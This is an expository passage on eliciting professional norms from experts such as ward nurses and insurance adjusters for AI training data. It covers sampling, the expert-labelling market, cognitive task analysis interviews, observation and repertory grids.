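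When people's experiences are similar, new interviews soon stop adding much. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tracked when each theme first appeared in 30 interviews with women in Ghana. The first six interviews produced 80 of the 109 themes, and the first twelve produced 100. Documenting experts' skills may require more people. Chao and Salvendy (1994) asked six expert programmers to explain how they had solved a set of problems. No programmer could report more than 41% of the steps in diagnosing a fault, but together they reported 87%. For interpreting a program, the most any one of them reported was 29%, and together they reported 62%.

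The number needed depends on how rarely people mention a norm. If a share p of nurses would mention it, the chance that at least one of n nurses does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If half of experts would mention a particular norm, three interviews give an 88% chance of hearing it. If only one in ten would, the chance is 27% with three interviews and 72% with twelve, and reaching 90% takes 22 interviews.

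This formula treats nurses' answers as independent, but nurses on one ward learn from each other. Norms also differ between hospitals. Amber Barnato and colleagues (2012) observed intensive care at two American teaching hospitals. Staff at one tended to start life support as a trial with a time limit, while at the other its use was more open-ended. Survey statisticians have a correction for such clustering:

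effective number of experts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of experts per workplace and ρ is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from differences between workplaces. If ρ is 0.3, twenty nurses from one ward provide about as much information about the profession's views as three independent nurses. Five from each of four wards provide about as much as nine, and two from each of ten wards about as much as fifteen. But with only two nurses per ward, a developer can't tell a ward's custom from one nurse's opinion. A reasonable start is five people at each of four dissimilar workplaces, adding more workplaces for as long as each new one reveals norms not found at the others.

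### Which cases to ask about

Most of a nurse's decisions are easy, and easy cases reveal little about a norm because every plausible policy gives the same answer, as in the archive of burst-pipe claims. Four kinds of case are more informative:

- In a difficult case, the practitioner hesitated or asked someone else, so she is more likely to remember what she weighed up.
- After a near miss, colleagues have usually discussed who should have done what, which is where norms get put into words.
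- Wrong hunches counteract people's habit of telling success stories. They also separate the norm from the result. If nurses approve of a call about a patient who turned out to be merely cold, their norm is about reasonable concern, not about being right.
- Cases that a novice would get wrong bring out what insiders find too obvious to mention. Recently qualified nurses are a good source because they remember being corrected.

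The developer should add some ordinary cases for comparison and, as in an audit of records, include decisions not to act. For the surgical ward, a sampling grid might look like this (all the patients are invented and score below 5, so the protocol does not decide the matter):

| Kind of case | Nurse called the surgeon | Nurse did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Grey patient with a score of 2, after the surgeon has already come twice that night | Score of 4 in a man with lung disease who usually scores 4 |
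| Near miss | She called an hour after noticing a change, and he reached intensive care just in time | She waited, and the next shift found him bleeding |
| Wrong hunch | He was grey because he was cold | She blamed a noisy ward for his restlessness, but he had an infection |
| Novice would err | He has stopped complaining about the food | Score of 4 just after walking back from the bathroom |
| Ordinary | Score of 4 and rising since noon | Score of 1, eating breakfast |

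Two cases per cell from each of two wards would make 40 cases. The developer should also estimate how common each kind of case is in ordinary work, because otherwise a model trained on the grid may act as if half of all patients need a call.

Experts should judge each case before they learn how it ended. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave anesthesiologists descriptions of cases in which a patient had been injured, in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent. Likewise, a nurse who knows that a patient bled may condemn a decision to wait that she would otherwise have accepted.

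### The market for expert judgment

Many developers buy experts' time from companies such as Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and social workers on part-time contracts (Bloomberg Law, *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job*, April 2026). The market is growing fast. Mercor was paying contractors more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*, and roughly twice that by July 2026. In November, its chief executive announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026).

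Advertised pay can be high. In July 2026 a Mercor listing offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). By October, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But Mercor pays an average of about $133 per contractor per day, which is about 80 minutes' pay at $100 an hour. Most contractors must therefore work short hours or earn much less than the advertised rates.

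Mercor recruits quickly. Applicants fill in a form and talk to an AI interviewer, and Mercor's staff review the result, according to Fortune (2026). The company told Fortune it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. The interview lasts 20 minutes and candidates can retake it up to three times, according to Contrary Research, which follows technology companies for investors. It assesses knowledge, reasoning and how clearly candidates communicate. This favours people who explain themselves well, so it is a poor way to find a nurse whose knowledge is tacit. An interviewer outside the ward also can't find out whether her colleagues trust her.

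Applicants also tend to come from particular groups. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time workers looking for extra income. A recent graduate may never have learned the norms of the profession, while a laid-off adjuster may know them well but no longer has colleagues to ask.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an American magazine report, describes a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software before starting work for Mercor. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her whose model she was training. She enjoyed the work, but managers paused the project after two days and then cancelled it. Contractors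 also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Secrecy protects the client, but it stops a nurse from asking a colleague whether she would have done the same, which is the best available way to check whether something is a norm.

Time pressure also forces raters to rely on what they can see quickly, such as length and tone. One person who rated Google's AI products had 30 minutes to read, check and rate about 500 words, and later only 15, according to Guardian reporting summarized in Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

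The market also covers some professions better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 5 of 7 legal occupations as covered by the AI benchmarks it surveyed, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Benchmarks test models rather than train them, but developers are likely to buy training data for the work on which they compete. Mary L. Gray, co-author of *Ghost Work*, sees a gap in the buyers' skills. She told Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, that technology researchers have no training in studying "the social dynamics and interactions that make us tick".

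### Getting and keeping cooperation

Developers inside a large organisation can't just order its experts to help. At the fashion company, the head of allocators supervised all ten and told them to offer the developers time for interviews. The store managers had no common supervisor like this. They worked under 36 district managers, so the developers had to go through a regional manager and then a district manager to reach each one. The allocators also cared more about the project. Allocation was their whole job, and they kept asking about the project and suggesting features. Scheduling was a small part of a store manager's day, and on one visit the developers waited nearly half an hour and saw only an assistant manager.

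The allocators welcomed the resulting tool, but management stopped the scheduling project. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to how the work and the organisation were structured, since the same developers used the same methods on both projects. Two projects are too few to show which difference mattered most. Still, the comparison suggests choosing decisions that experts regard as central to their job, such as a ward nurse's decision to call a surgeon, rather than tasks like filling in a bed-management form.

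*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 weeks a researcher spent in 2025 with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team first hoped to record the university's teaching consultants at work, but gave up because recording would require consent, discourage lecturers from coming and damage their trust. It then recorded a few staged consultations, but these were slow to clean up and did not read like conversations with a chatbot. Finally, it built a simulated lecturer and paid 18 experts by the hour to advise it in writing.

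The experts produced more than 130 dialogues. The problems became repetitive, and one consultant, who could manage only two or three conversations at a time, looked for more interesting problems to stay engaged. Some cases were therefore chosen partly to relieve boredom. The dialogues were too few for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic ones in the same style and, for lack of time, used them without checking them. Any norm that the experts had left out of their short typed answers was therefore probably missing from the training data too.

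The experts also struggled to design the criteria by which a judge model would score the chatbot. In three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, people kept losing track of whether they were evaluating the chatbot or the criteria. They could not change a criterion and see how the scores changed, so they made only small edits. Rating whole conversations later proved so tedious that the developers took over, believing they had a reasonable sense by then of what the experts would say. This was one small team at one university, but none of these difficulties is specific to teaching. Other projects could give experts the criteria in advance, let them speak instead of typing, and show them the effect of each edit immediately.

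### Reasons to hold back

One of the consultants described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it was trying to take the consultant's job. This fear has some basis. A speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor found that the models no longer needed her corrections after about a week, Human Resources Director reports. A contractor whose pay ends when the model has learned her job has a good reason to teach it slowly. At the fashion company, an allocator told the developers that with perfect sales forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore". The allocators still supported the better forecasting tool that the developers went on to build, so fear of replacement does not always stop experts from cooperating.

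Fear of liability discourages people from describing the near misses and wrong hunches that a developer needs to learn about. A nurse who explains why she waited to act creates a record that a patient's lawyer might obtain. American federal law allows certificates that protect identifiable research data from subpoenas, but a company collecting training data may not qualify for one. This legal risk is another reason to ask about general practice, and the developer should keep no link between names and cases.

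Patient confidentiality limits what a nurse may tell an interviewer, and removing the patient's name is not enough if the case is unusual. The interviewer can ask her to change every detail that made no difference to her decision. The details she keeps then show what she thinks mattered. In American law, attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, so neither a paralegal nor her firm can waive it for a fee. Legal ethics rules do allow hypothetical cases if nobody could recognise the client from them. Keeping this information confidential also depends on the developer's security. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of a data breach.

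### What consent and payment can fix

Workers object that the work is insecure and intrusive and may destroy their own occupation. Some contractors have told reporters that the company they worked for treated them "like cattle". According to Futurism, about 86% of data workers in one survey struggled to pay their bills, although the survey covered a much broader group than nurses and lawyers.

Experts also have good reasons to take part. The pay can be excellent, and some of the university's consultants enjoyed learning about AI. One, a self-described AI sceptic, was glad to be included because a project needs a range of opinions. The stronger reason is that a developer will build something whether or not the right people help. The fashion company's scheduling tool followed the finance managers' target, largely because those managers had given the developers the most attention. The developers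 dropped the store managers' concern for their senior staff. If nurses refuse to take part, a model may learn from doctors and administrators how nurses ought to behave.

Better terms would meet several of the workers' objections. A contract can name the client and the purpose, guarantee a minimum number of paid hours and promise notice of cancellation. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush and, unlike a fee per norm, doesn't reward experts for inventing norms. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts whether their contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and limiting reuse through licence-like agreements. They also suggest offering experts authorship or a share of the rights, and having them regularly review synthetic examples. Trust also matters, since the university's consultants said they would have been less comfortable contributing to a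 commercial project.

Some objections remain under any contract. A developer can delete a nurse's interview but can't easily remove what a trained model learned from it. The norms she describes also belong to the colleagues she learned them from, who receive no fee and may lose work because of what she sells. An agreement with a union or professional association could give those colleagues a say, and perhaps a share of the money, but it could not guarantee their jobs.

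### Where the next experts will come from

Nurses, adjusters and paralegals learn norms by doing junior work under people who already hold them. If AI takes over that work, fewer people will become experts. *The training crisis*, by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, April 2026), makes this argument about lawyers. Lawyers learn judgment by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on negotiations and having a senior partner harshly criticise their work. People can learn to use AI well in weeks or months, but legal judgment takes years to develop, and AI targets the tasks juniors have practised on.

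Something similar has already happened in surgery. Matthew Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, found that robotic equipment let a senior surgeon operate with much less help, so trainees mostly watched when they would once have assisted. A minority became skilled anyway, often by finding unofficial ways to practise. The argument is weaker for ward nursing, where someone still has to wash, turn and look at the patient, than for claims and paralegal work, much of which is done on documents. Firms could also create new kinds of practice, for example by having juniors judge old cases and compare their answers with a senior colleague's.

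A shortage would hurt AI developers too, because norms change and models need updating. An adjuster who starts work in 2027 beside a model trained on today's norms will learn some of them from the model. If the model's developer interviews her in 2032, her answers may repeat its own earlier data. Developers therefore have a reason to record the year of each judgment and how much the expert has worked with AI. They could also pay for a trainee to sit in on the interviews. The trainee would learn from the expert's answers, and her naive questions would improve the interview.

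## Interviewing experts about real cases and watching them work

If a developer asked well-chosen nurses how they decide when to call a surgeon, the nurses would answer in good faith but leave out much of what they do. People who use cognitive task analysis expect such omissions. It is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgments and decisions behind skilled work.

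### What surgeons leave out

In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) tested that assumption on cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three experts teaching it and compared the transcripts with a list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out |
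|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The surgeons mentioned about half of the actions but explained how to perform only 13% of them. In later interviews, the surgeons first described the operation freely and covered an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%). Interviewers then asked specific questions, and the average rose to about 31 steps (66%), with a third still missing.

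These percentages are very rough because there were only three surgeons, and the 73% for decisions represents 3.6 steps out of five. The list of steps also came from interviews with expert surgeons, so it could not include a step that all of them forgot, and the real omissions may be larger. But if one surgeon's personal habit got onto the list, everyone else would seem to have omitted it. The researchers compared transcripts, so a step that a surgeon silently showed with his hands would also count as omitted.

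Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, reviewed 80 clinical studies and repeated the claim that experts may leave out up to 70% of what a task requires. The study they cite covers teaching the same operation, so it doesn't establish 70% as a general figure. The broader finding that experts leave out a lot is more trustworthy. The expert programmers whom Chao and Salvendy questioned also reported well under half of their steps.

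### The Critical Decision Method

Nearly half of the studies that Swaby and colleagues reviewed used the Critical Decision Method, an interview that takes an expert repeatedly through one real, difficult case. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying officers who command firefighters. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) argue that an experienced commander usually recognizes the kind of fire he is facing and acts on the first workable plan that occurs to him, improving or rejecting it if there is time. They didn't just ask officers how they chose between options, because the answer might describe a comparison that never took place.

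The interview goes over the same events several times, in more detail each time. For the nurse who called the surgeon about the grey patient, it would go like this:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for a case in which experience mattered, so that somebody with less of it might have failed. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents from the previous three months. They found that people seemed to remember dramatic ones well even after a year, having thought and talked about them since. That is also a reason for caution, because a story can change with retelling.
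2. **Hear the story once.** The nurse tells it from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear up confusion. Klein and MacGregor found that this made the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator, and that officers cooperated better.
3. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer writes down what happened and when, and the nurse corrects it. A sketch of the ward often helps.
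4. **Mark the shifts in assessment.** These are the points at which she changed her mind about what was going on.
5. **Probe each shift.** The interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next and what else she could have done.
6. **Change the case.** The interviewer asks what she would have done if some detail had been different, and what a novice would have missed.

The timeline might look like this:

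| Time | What happened | What the nurse thought |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | He grumbles about the porridge; his score is 1 | Recovering normally |
| 12:30 | He leaves his lunch and says nothing about it | Perhaps he is tired |
| 14:00 | He is grey and picking at the sheet; his score is 2 | Something is wrong |
| 14:05 | She phones the surgeon | The bowel may be leaking |

The right-hand column is the reason for doing the interview, since the chart would contain only the two scores and the phone call. The column also shows that she became suspicious at lunch, an hour and a half before she acted on it. If the interviewer had asked only why she called, she would probably have mentioned his skin but forgotten about his lunch.

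The questions below adapt Klein and MacGregor's types of probe to this patient:

| What the interviewer wants to know | Sample probe |
|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see or hear at two o'clock that you hadn't at half past twelve? |
| Expectations | If he had only been tired, what would you have expected to find at two? |
| Goals | What did you want the surgeon to do? |
| Alternatives | What else could a nurse have done at that point, and why didn't you? |
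| Past cases | Did he remind you of another patient? |
| Changed facts | Would you have called if his color had been normal? |
| Novice errors | What would a nurse in her first month have made of him? |

Past cases can explain decisions that otherwise look arbitrary. One fire officer ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after its supports burned away. The question about novices helps because the nurse can easily picture a beginner being pleased that a patient has stopped complaining about the food, even if she would never think to say that the patient's silence matters.

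Interviewers should also ask open questions first. A question like "Did you notice his skin?" supplies the cue, and the nurse may sincerely agree that she noticed it. The notes should record which cues she mentioned before anybody prompted her.

### A shorter version for beginners

A full interview lasts up to two hours and takes practice to do well. In the 1990s the US Navy wanted something that its instructors could use without years of apprenticeship. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton responded with Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, which they published in 1998. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes its three parts, which an interviewer can use separately or together:

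- In the **task diagram**, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which of them need difficult thinking. This takes 20 minutes or less. An adjuster might say that checking the policy is routine but that going through the family's list of belongings is not.
- In the **knowledge audit**, the interviewer asks for short examples of different aspects of expertise, such as spotting something odd, improvising or knowing a trick of the trade. For each one, the interviewer asks which cues the expert used and what makes it hard for a beginner.
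- In the **simulation interview**, the expert works through a prepared case, and the interviewer then goes back over each judgment she made. Nobody has to find a suitable incident or reconstruct its timeline.

Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, lists questions for the knowledge audit. One is about times when the expert's own judgment disagreed with the data or equipment. For the adjuster, that might be a claim she paid even though the company's software had flagged it as suspicious. Another, about a time when she noticed something that others missed, invites flattering stories, and Hoffman follows it with "Were you right?"

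To test the method, Militello gave psychology graduate students a six-hour workshop. Twelve then interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Specialists in the two fields and cognitive psychologists rated the students' material without knowing each student's interview group. Militello concludes that the students obtained accurate and relevant information about how the experts think. A developer can therefore expect a capable beginner to do useful interviews after about a day's training. But short examples contain less context than a two-hour account of one case, so they are better for identifying which parts of the work require judgment than for supplying complete training cases.

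### Nurses who detect a bowel disease

Militello had earlier used the full Critical Decision Method with nurses who care for premature babies. In necrotizing enterocolitis, part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) cites death rates of 20% to 40% among babies who developed the disease. Early treatment is critical, but the first signs are faint, and most premature babies show some of them at one time or another.

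She studied 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones from three hospitals. The first group had at least five years of experience in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had named them as experts in assessing patients. The second group had one to three years. Interviewers asked each nurse for a case in which she correctly suspected the disease, then for one in which her suspicion was wrong and one in which she missed the early signs or attributed them to another cause.

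The researchers divided these stories wherever the nurse's assessment shifted. There were 117 of these shifts, an average of 3.8 per incident. For each shift they coded the cues, how concerned the nurse was, whether she suspected the disease, and what she did. Two people independently coded the same 24 shifts. Their agreement appears below as kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

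| What the coders recorded | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Cues | 0.808 |
| Level of concern | 0.815 |
| Whether she suspected the disease | 0.739 |
| What she did | 0.495 |

The coders agreed least about the nurses' actions, although one might expect actions to be the easiest to code. If chance alone would make two coders agree on 40% of shifts, a kappa of 0.495 means that they agreed on about 70%. Agreement on actions matters most for learning when nurses call a doctor, so the coding instructions should distinguish between calling, telling a senior nurse and continuing to watch. The sample was only 24 shifts, and another 24 could easily have produced different coefficients.

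Nursing textbooks of the time listed the signs of the disease without saying which came early, and most concentrated on the abdomen. The interviews produced three groups:

| Group | Signs |
|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | Swelling belly, milk left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel, vomiting |
| Signs of infection | Changes in color or activity, more pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats, unstable temperature, poor circulation, greater need for oxygen, the look of the baby |
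| Late signs in the gut | Hard, tender or discolored belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool, a dramatic change in any early sign |

An experienced nurse who notices one or two early signs in the gut becomes suspicious and starts looking for others. If she finds two or more together with signs of infection, she usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge, who can stop the baby's feeds. If she sees any late sign, she calls the doctor immediately. She also judges each sign by what she knows about the particular baby. When something looks abnormal, she searches the chart for a harmless explanation before she worries.

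This is close to what a developer needs for the surgical ward, because it connects combinations of cues to an expected action. But it is weaker evidence of the norm than it seems, because Militello recorded what nurses did, not what they would think of a colleague who had waited for a second sign. Also, "the look of the baby" is only a name for a cue. A nurse from the same unit would know what it means, but a model would need many examples of babies with and without the look.

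Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that the less experienced group had too much experience, since all of them had nursed for at least two years. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses that did include beginners, supports her explanation. Its researchers combined group interviews with close observation and found that nurses at four levels of skill noticed different things and felt different degrees of responsibility for what happened to the patient.

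The lack of difference may also reflect the small sample, since five nurses are too few to reveal any but a very large difference. The interviews also took place after everyone knew how the baby had fared, and colleagues may have told the younger nurses which signs they should have noticed. The lack of difference is not a problem for a developer who is looking for norms. Experts should differ from juniors in a rare perceptual skill, but a norm that only experts knew would hardly be a norm of the unit.

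Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a similar study in 1993 on how neonatal nurses recognize sepsis in babies. Experienced nurses could often tell that a baby was infected before the blood tests came back, but at first they attributed this to intuition. When interviewers went through particular cases with them, they named specific cues, more than a third of which were not in the medical literature of the time. Some were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. According to Militello, nurses who had not taken part judged findings from this line of work accurate, specific and useful. Their judgment is better evidence than the interviewed nurses' approval, though a panel of nurses could share a mistaken belief.

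A later project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital tested whether such cues would work as training material. Clinicians trained by Militello interviewed 14 doctors about children with suspected sepsis and collected 23 incidents. Doctors relied heavily on cues that training mannequins lack, such as cold hands and feet, so the team packed the mannequins' hands and feet in ice. The team also slowed the scenarios down because the children described in the interviews had deteriorated gradually. A developer who writes cases for a model can make similar mistakes by leaving out details that are awkward to describe or by giving the patient's condition at only one moment.

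The results in Cincinnati are encouraging but inconclusive. In a trial with 18 doctors, the odds that an expert recognized sepsis in the simulator were 2.6 times a novice's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with no difference. Teachers at the hospital said trainees became better at spotting sepsis, and the hospital has kept the scenarios in its curriculum.

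### Thinking aloud

Interviews about past cases depend on memory. Thinking aloud avoids this because the expert speaks while she works. However, early comparisons of techniques found it inefficient for learning a field's concepts, and the recordings take a long time to transcribe. Hoffman estimates seven to ten hours for each hour of thinking aloud, because people hesitate and break off. Speech recognition has removed most of that work, but someone still has to interpret each statement.

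Thinking aloud works better than an interview when the work is solitary, takes place on paper or a screen, and consists of many small judgments that the expert will soon forget. A day after going through a list of 200 ruined belongings, an adjuster will remember the watch, but not that she paused at the third pair of children's skis and decided that the family had three children. Thinking aloud doesn't work during a phone call, and a nurse can't easily do it at the bedside. It also gives poor results when a judgment is so quick that the expert has nothing to say, as is probably the case with recognizing a grey face.

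When the researcher tells the adjuster to "keep talking", she only has to voice what she is already thinking. Asking her to "explain why you are doing that" gives her a second task, and she may become more careful and consistent than she normally is. A developer who wants to see ordinary practice should ask for explanations afterwards.

### Shadowing

Watching people work shows what they don't think to mention and where their practice differs from their description of it. McKnight (2004) observed critical care nurses who expressed respect for evidence-based practice but had no time or opportunity to read research during their shifts. An interviewer who never visited the unit could easily have recorded consulting research as a norm, and a model trained on that norm would behave differently from the nurses there.

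An observer can also see people enforcing norms, as when a senior nurse takes a phone out of a trainee's hand or a paralegal stops talking as a stranger enters the room. The observer can learn more from these moments than from a list of tasks. They should write down the exact words, who was present and what had just happened, then ask about the incident within the hour.

Observation is slow because important cases are rare. Suppose a nurse calls a surgeon about a patient with a low score once in every five 12-hour shifts. An observer would need about 60 hours to see one such call and 1,200 hours to see 20. Twenty two-hour interviews, each about one call, would cover as many cases in 40 hours, including calls made at three in the morning. An observer also can't see a decision not to call, since it looks the same as walking past a bed.

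It therefore makes sense to shadow experts first and interview them afterwards. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes this order in a neonatal unit that was about to receive FLORENCE, an expert system for choosing ventilator settings. The researchers studied how the unit worked before conducting Critical Decision Method interviews, because staff may reject a system that doesn't fit local practice. Of the 80 studies in Swaby and colleagues' review, 73 used interviews, 27 used observation and 10 used thinking aloud. More than half combined several sources of data.

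### Whether to believe what experts report

All of these interviews assume that people can report something true about their own judgment. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that they often can't. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

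Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their actions by offering a plausible theory, much the same one an outsider would offer, rather than by looking inward to find the cause. If so, a nurse who says she called because the patient was grey may be telling the interviewer what nurses believe about grey patients rather than what made her call.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what the researcher asks for. People can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, or were attending to a moment before, but if asked about something that never entered their attention, they will guess. Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were about information of this second kind. A shopper who picked up one pair of stockings could not observe the effect of its position, which appears only when one compares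 the choices of many shoppers. A 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best found that thinking aloud did not measurably change how well people performed, but asking them to explain themselves did.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. An interviewer can fairly ask experts what they looked at next, but asking what made them decide is asking for a theory. However, Ericsson and Simon's defense covers reports made during a task or straight after it, and the Critical Decision Method often uses memories that are weeks or months old. Its users can point to a study, cited by Militello, in which people told the same story three and five months after the first interview. This shows that the stories are stable, but they could still be inaccurate, since a nurse could misremember the color of a patient's skin in the same way every time.

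Nisbett and Wilson's criticism matters less for norms than for skills. Suppose the nurse really called because she was about to go on her break and didn't want to leave the patient with an agency nurse. Her statement that he looked grey is then a poor account of why she called, but it may still be a good account of what her colleagues accept as a reason for calling. To learn which cues drive her decisions, a developer has to check what she says against her choices. But finding out whether other nurses would accept the same reason is enough to learn what counts as a good one on the ward.

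### Results and costs

The most direct evidence that these methods capture something useful comes from teaching. Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon (2013) combined studies that compared courses based on cognitive task analysis with other courses on the same subject. Learners in the courses based on task analysis did better by 0.87 standard deviations, which would put the average one ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. The benefit varied with the method and the setting, and some of it may have come from researchers putting more effort into the rest of the course after months of interviews. The learners were also people, who could fill gaps in the material with common sense and ask the teacher questions, so there is no good reason to expect the same gain from a model trained on the same interviews.

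Most of the time goes into work after the interview. Twenty two-hour interviews produce 40 hours of recordings, which would have taken 280 to 400 hours to transcribe by hand at Hoffman's rate for thinking aloud. Software transcribes faster, but coding is slower because someone has to decide where a nurse's assessment changed and whether "he wasn't right" is a cue or a conclusion. In the neonatal study, Militello saved time by having two people code a fifth of the shifts and one person code the rest. Some teams now have language models conduct interviews, which saves the interviewer's time but not the expert's.

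The findings also need checking with people outside the interviews, because one nurse's vivid story about a patient's fingernails might otherwise be recorded as a standard of the profession. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues collected cues and decisions from experts for a course on recognizing sepsis. They paired the interviews with a Delphi study, in which a panel answers successive questionnaires until its views converge.

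### Tone, fairness and deference

Case interviews readily yield cues, the order of events and what the expert expected to happen, but they are less good at revealing norms about how people should treat each other. The standard probes cover what the expert knew, wanted and could have done. Klein's group developed them with fire officers, whose decisions about how to fight a fire raise few questions of courtesy. The nurse's timeline includes the line "She phones the surgeon", but the ward's staff may have firm views about whether she should try the junior doctor first, how she should speak to the surgeon and how much she should apologize for waking him.

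Experts sometimes bring up such norms unprompted. In *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* (Islam, Weir and colleagues, 2015), ten specialists each described a difficult case. Social and emotional pressure was one of three things that made cases hard, along with patients who fitted no pattern and a poor understanding of the situation. One specialist said that not prescribing an antibiotic may be more responsible, but that if the patient then gets worse, colleagues will ask why the doctor did nothing, whereas they shrug off a complication caused by the antibiotic. The interviewers had asked about infections, but the specialist also described an unwritten norm about blame, which might explain many prescriptions that the medical facts do not.

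A developer can't rely on such luck, but can ask about these norms directly with two further probes that are not part of the published methods. They work best at the end of a case interview, when the details are fresh.

**"How could a nurse have made this same call and still lost her colleagues' respect?"** Because the decision to call was right, the nurse has to talk about how the call was made. She might say that a colleague once apologized for so long that the surgeon never heard how worried she was, or that another went over the junior doctor's head. The interviewer should ask for the words she actually used on the phone and then for a version that would have been wrong, since the two differ only in tone, which is easier to demonstrate than to describe.

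**"Keep the facts the same and change the person. What would you do differently, and would you defend it?"** The adjuster might give an elderly widower another month to find his receipts and be happy to tell anyone so, which suggests a norm of fairness. If she says she would raise her offer if the family had a lawyer, but wouldn't like to see this in a newspaper, she is describing what adjusters do, as Ross did, and not what they respect. For the nurse, the interviewer could replace the surgeon with one who shouts and ask whether she would wait longer before calling him.

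Experts may need time to answer. Hoffman warns that practitioners often fall silent when asked about their tools' faults, because they have worked around the faults without thinking about them. He advises interviewers to wait and ask again. He also suggests asking whether people really follow each written procedure. A nurse who says that everyone skips a certain form can usually also name the forms that nobody would dare to skip.

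Even a patient interviewer can't rely on asking adjusters how their offer would change if the claimant were a different person. Few adjusters will say that they offer less to people without lawyers, and some do it without knowing. To find out, a developer has to give adjusters claims that differ only in whether the family has a lawyer, and compare their offers.

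## Inferring norms from judgments on constructed cases

Comparing adjusters' offers on claims that differ only in whether the claimant has a lawyer is a simple way to learn their standards without asking for them. Psychologists have developed several more elaborate methods that work the same way. The expert judges a set of cases, and the researcher infers her standards from the pattern of her judgments.

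### Repertory grids

The clinical psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to learn how his patients saw the people around them. Builders of expert systems later used it to interview experts. The interviewer shows the expert three cases and asks how two are alike but different from the third. The expert describes the contrast in her own words and then rates every case on it. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until the expert has no new contrasts to offer.

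Suppose an adjuster brings five items from old claims. She compares the refrigerator, the sofa and the watch, and says anybody would own the first two. She then compares the skis, the camera and the sofa. The owners of the skis and the camera each told her something that lowered their own claim, such as an old scratch on the lens, while the sofa's owners insisted it had been perfect. Last, she compares the refrigerator, the skis and the camera, and says the first two families talked about managing without the item, while the camera's owner talked only about its price. The interviewer adds a last row for what she did with each claim.

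| 1 means | 5 means | Refrigerator | Watch | Skis | Camera | Sofa | Difference from last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anybody would own one | Few people would | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| They told me something against their claim | Everything was perfect | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| They talked about managing without it | They talked about the price | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| I paid without a receipt | I insisted on a receipt | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | |

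The right-hand column shows the total gap between each row and her decisions. The second row is by far the closest, so she may follow a norm that families earn some trust by volunteering an awkward fact. Nobody had mentioned candor before, and she might not have thought of it if asked for her reasons.

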